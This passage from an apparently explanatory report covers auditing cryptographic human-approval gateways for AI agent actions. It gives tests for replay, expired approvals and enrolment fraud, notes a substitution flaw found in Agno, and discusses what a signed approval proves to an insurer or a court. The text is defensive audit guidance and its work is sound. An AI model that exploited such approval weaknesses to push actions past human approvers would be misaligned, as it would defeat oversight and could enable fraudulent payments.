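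| 4. Freshness | Use an approval twice at once, after it expires, and after restoring an old copy of the gateway's database | The action runs again, or runs late |
| 5. Enrolment | Try to add a key for a new employee and to replace one through the help desk | A convincing story is enough |
| 6. Independent checks | Take ten past changes of bank details and find out whom the approver called | No record of the call, or a number that came from the request |
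| 7. Workload | Compare requests per person, time per decision and planted-request results | Approvals within seconds of requests that need a telephone call |

The auditor should repeat the technical tests after every significant update. A new version can stop simple replays but leave a substitution flaw in place, as Kodathala and colleagues found with Agno.

Paperwork can be misleading about the last two properties. A ticked "supplier called" box is weak evidence of a call if the telephone log shows none that afternoon. A short approval time doesn't prove that the approver skipped the call either, since they may have called the supplier before opening the request.

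### What a signed approval proves to others

Suppose the payment to account 9032 turns out to be fraudulent, and the company's insurer asks who approved it. With ASU, the insurer can use the action record, the signature and the approver's public key to check that the matching private key signed a request for exactly this payment, without having to trust the gateway. If the phone and gateway had shared a secret instead, the gateway could have produced the approval itself, and the insurer couldn't have determined which of the two had produced it.

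The insurer needs the enrolment record to identify the key's owner, because the signature doesn't, and evidence that nobody had replaced the key since enrolment. It may also want proof that the device requires a fingerprint for each signature. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that a determined approver could build a machine to press the button, but that approver would then find it hard to blame the agent.

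Kodathala and colleagues separate proof that a key signed an action from proof that its owner consented to it. Consent also depends on whether the approval page showed the action accurately and whether the approver decided from what it showed. The company can support the first by keeping each version of the page's code and a log of who changed it, but it has no comparable record of what the approver was thinking. A court may accept that every code was valid and still find that nobody consented, as in the second chipTAN case.

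The signature also cannot show that the approver understood the payment or had good reason to believe the supplier had changed banks. A phone log of a 16:45 call to the number in the contract, together with the account number the approver wrote down, would be better evidence of care.
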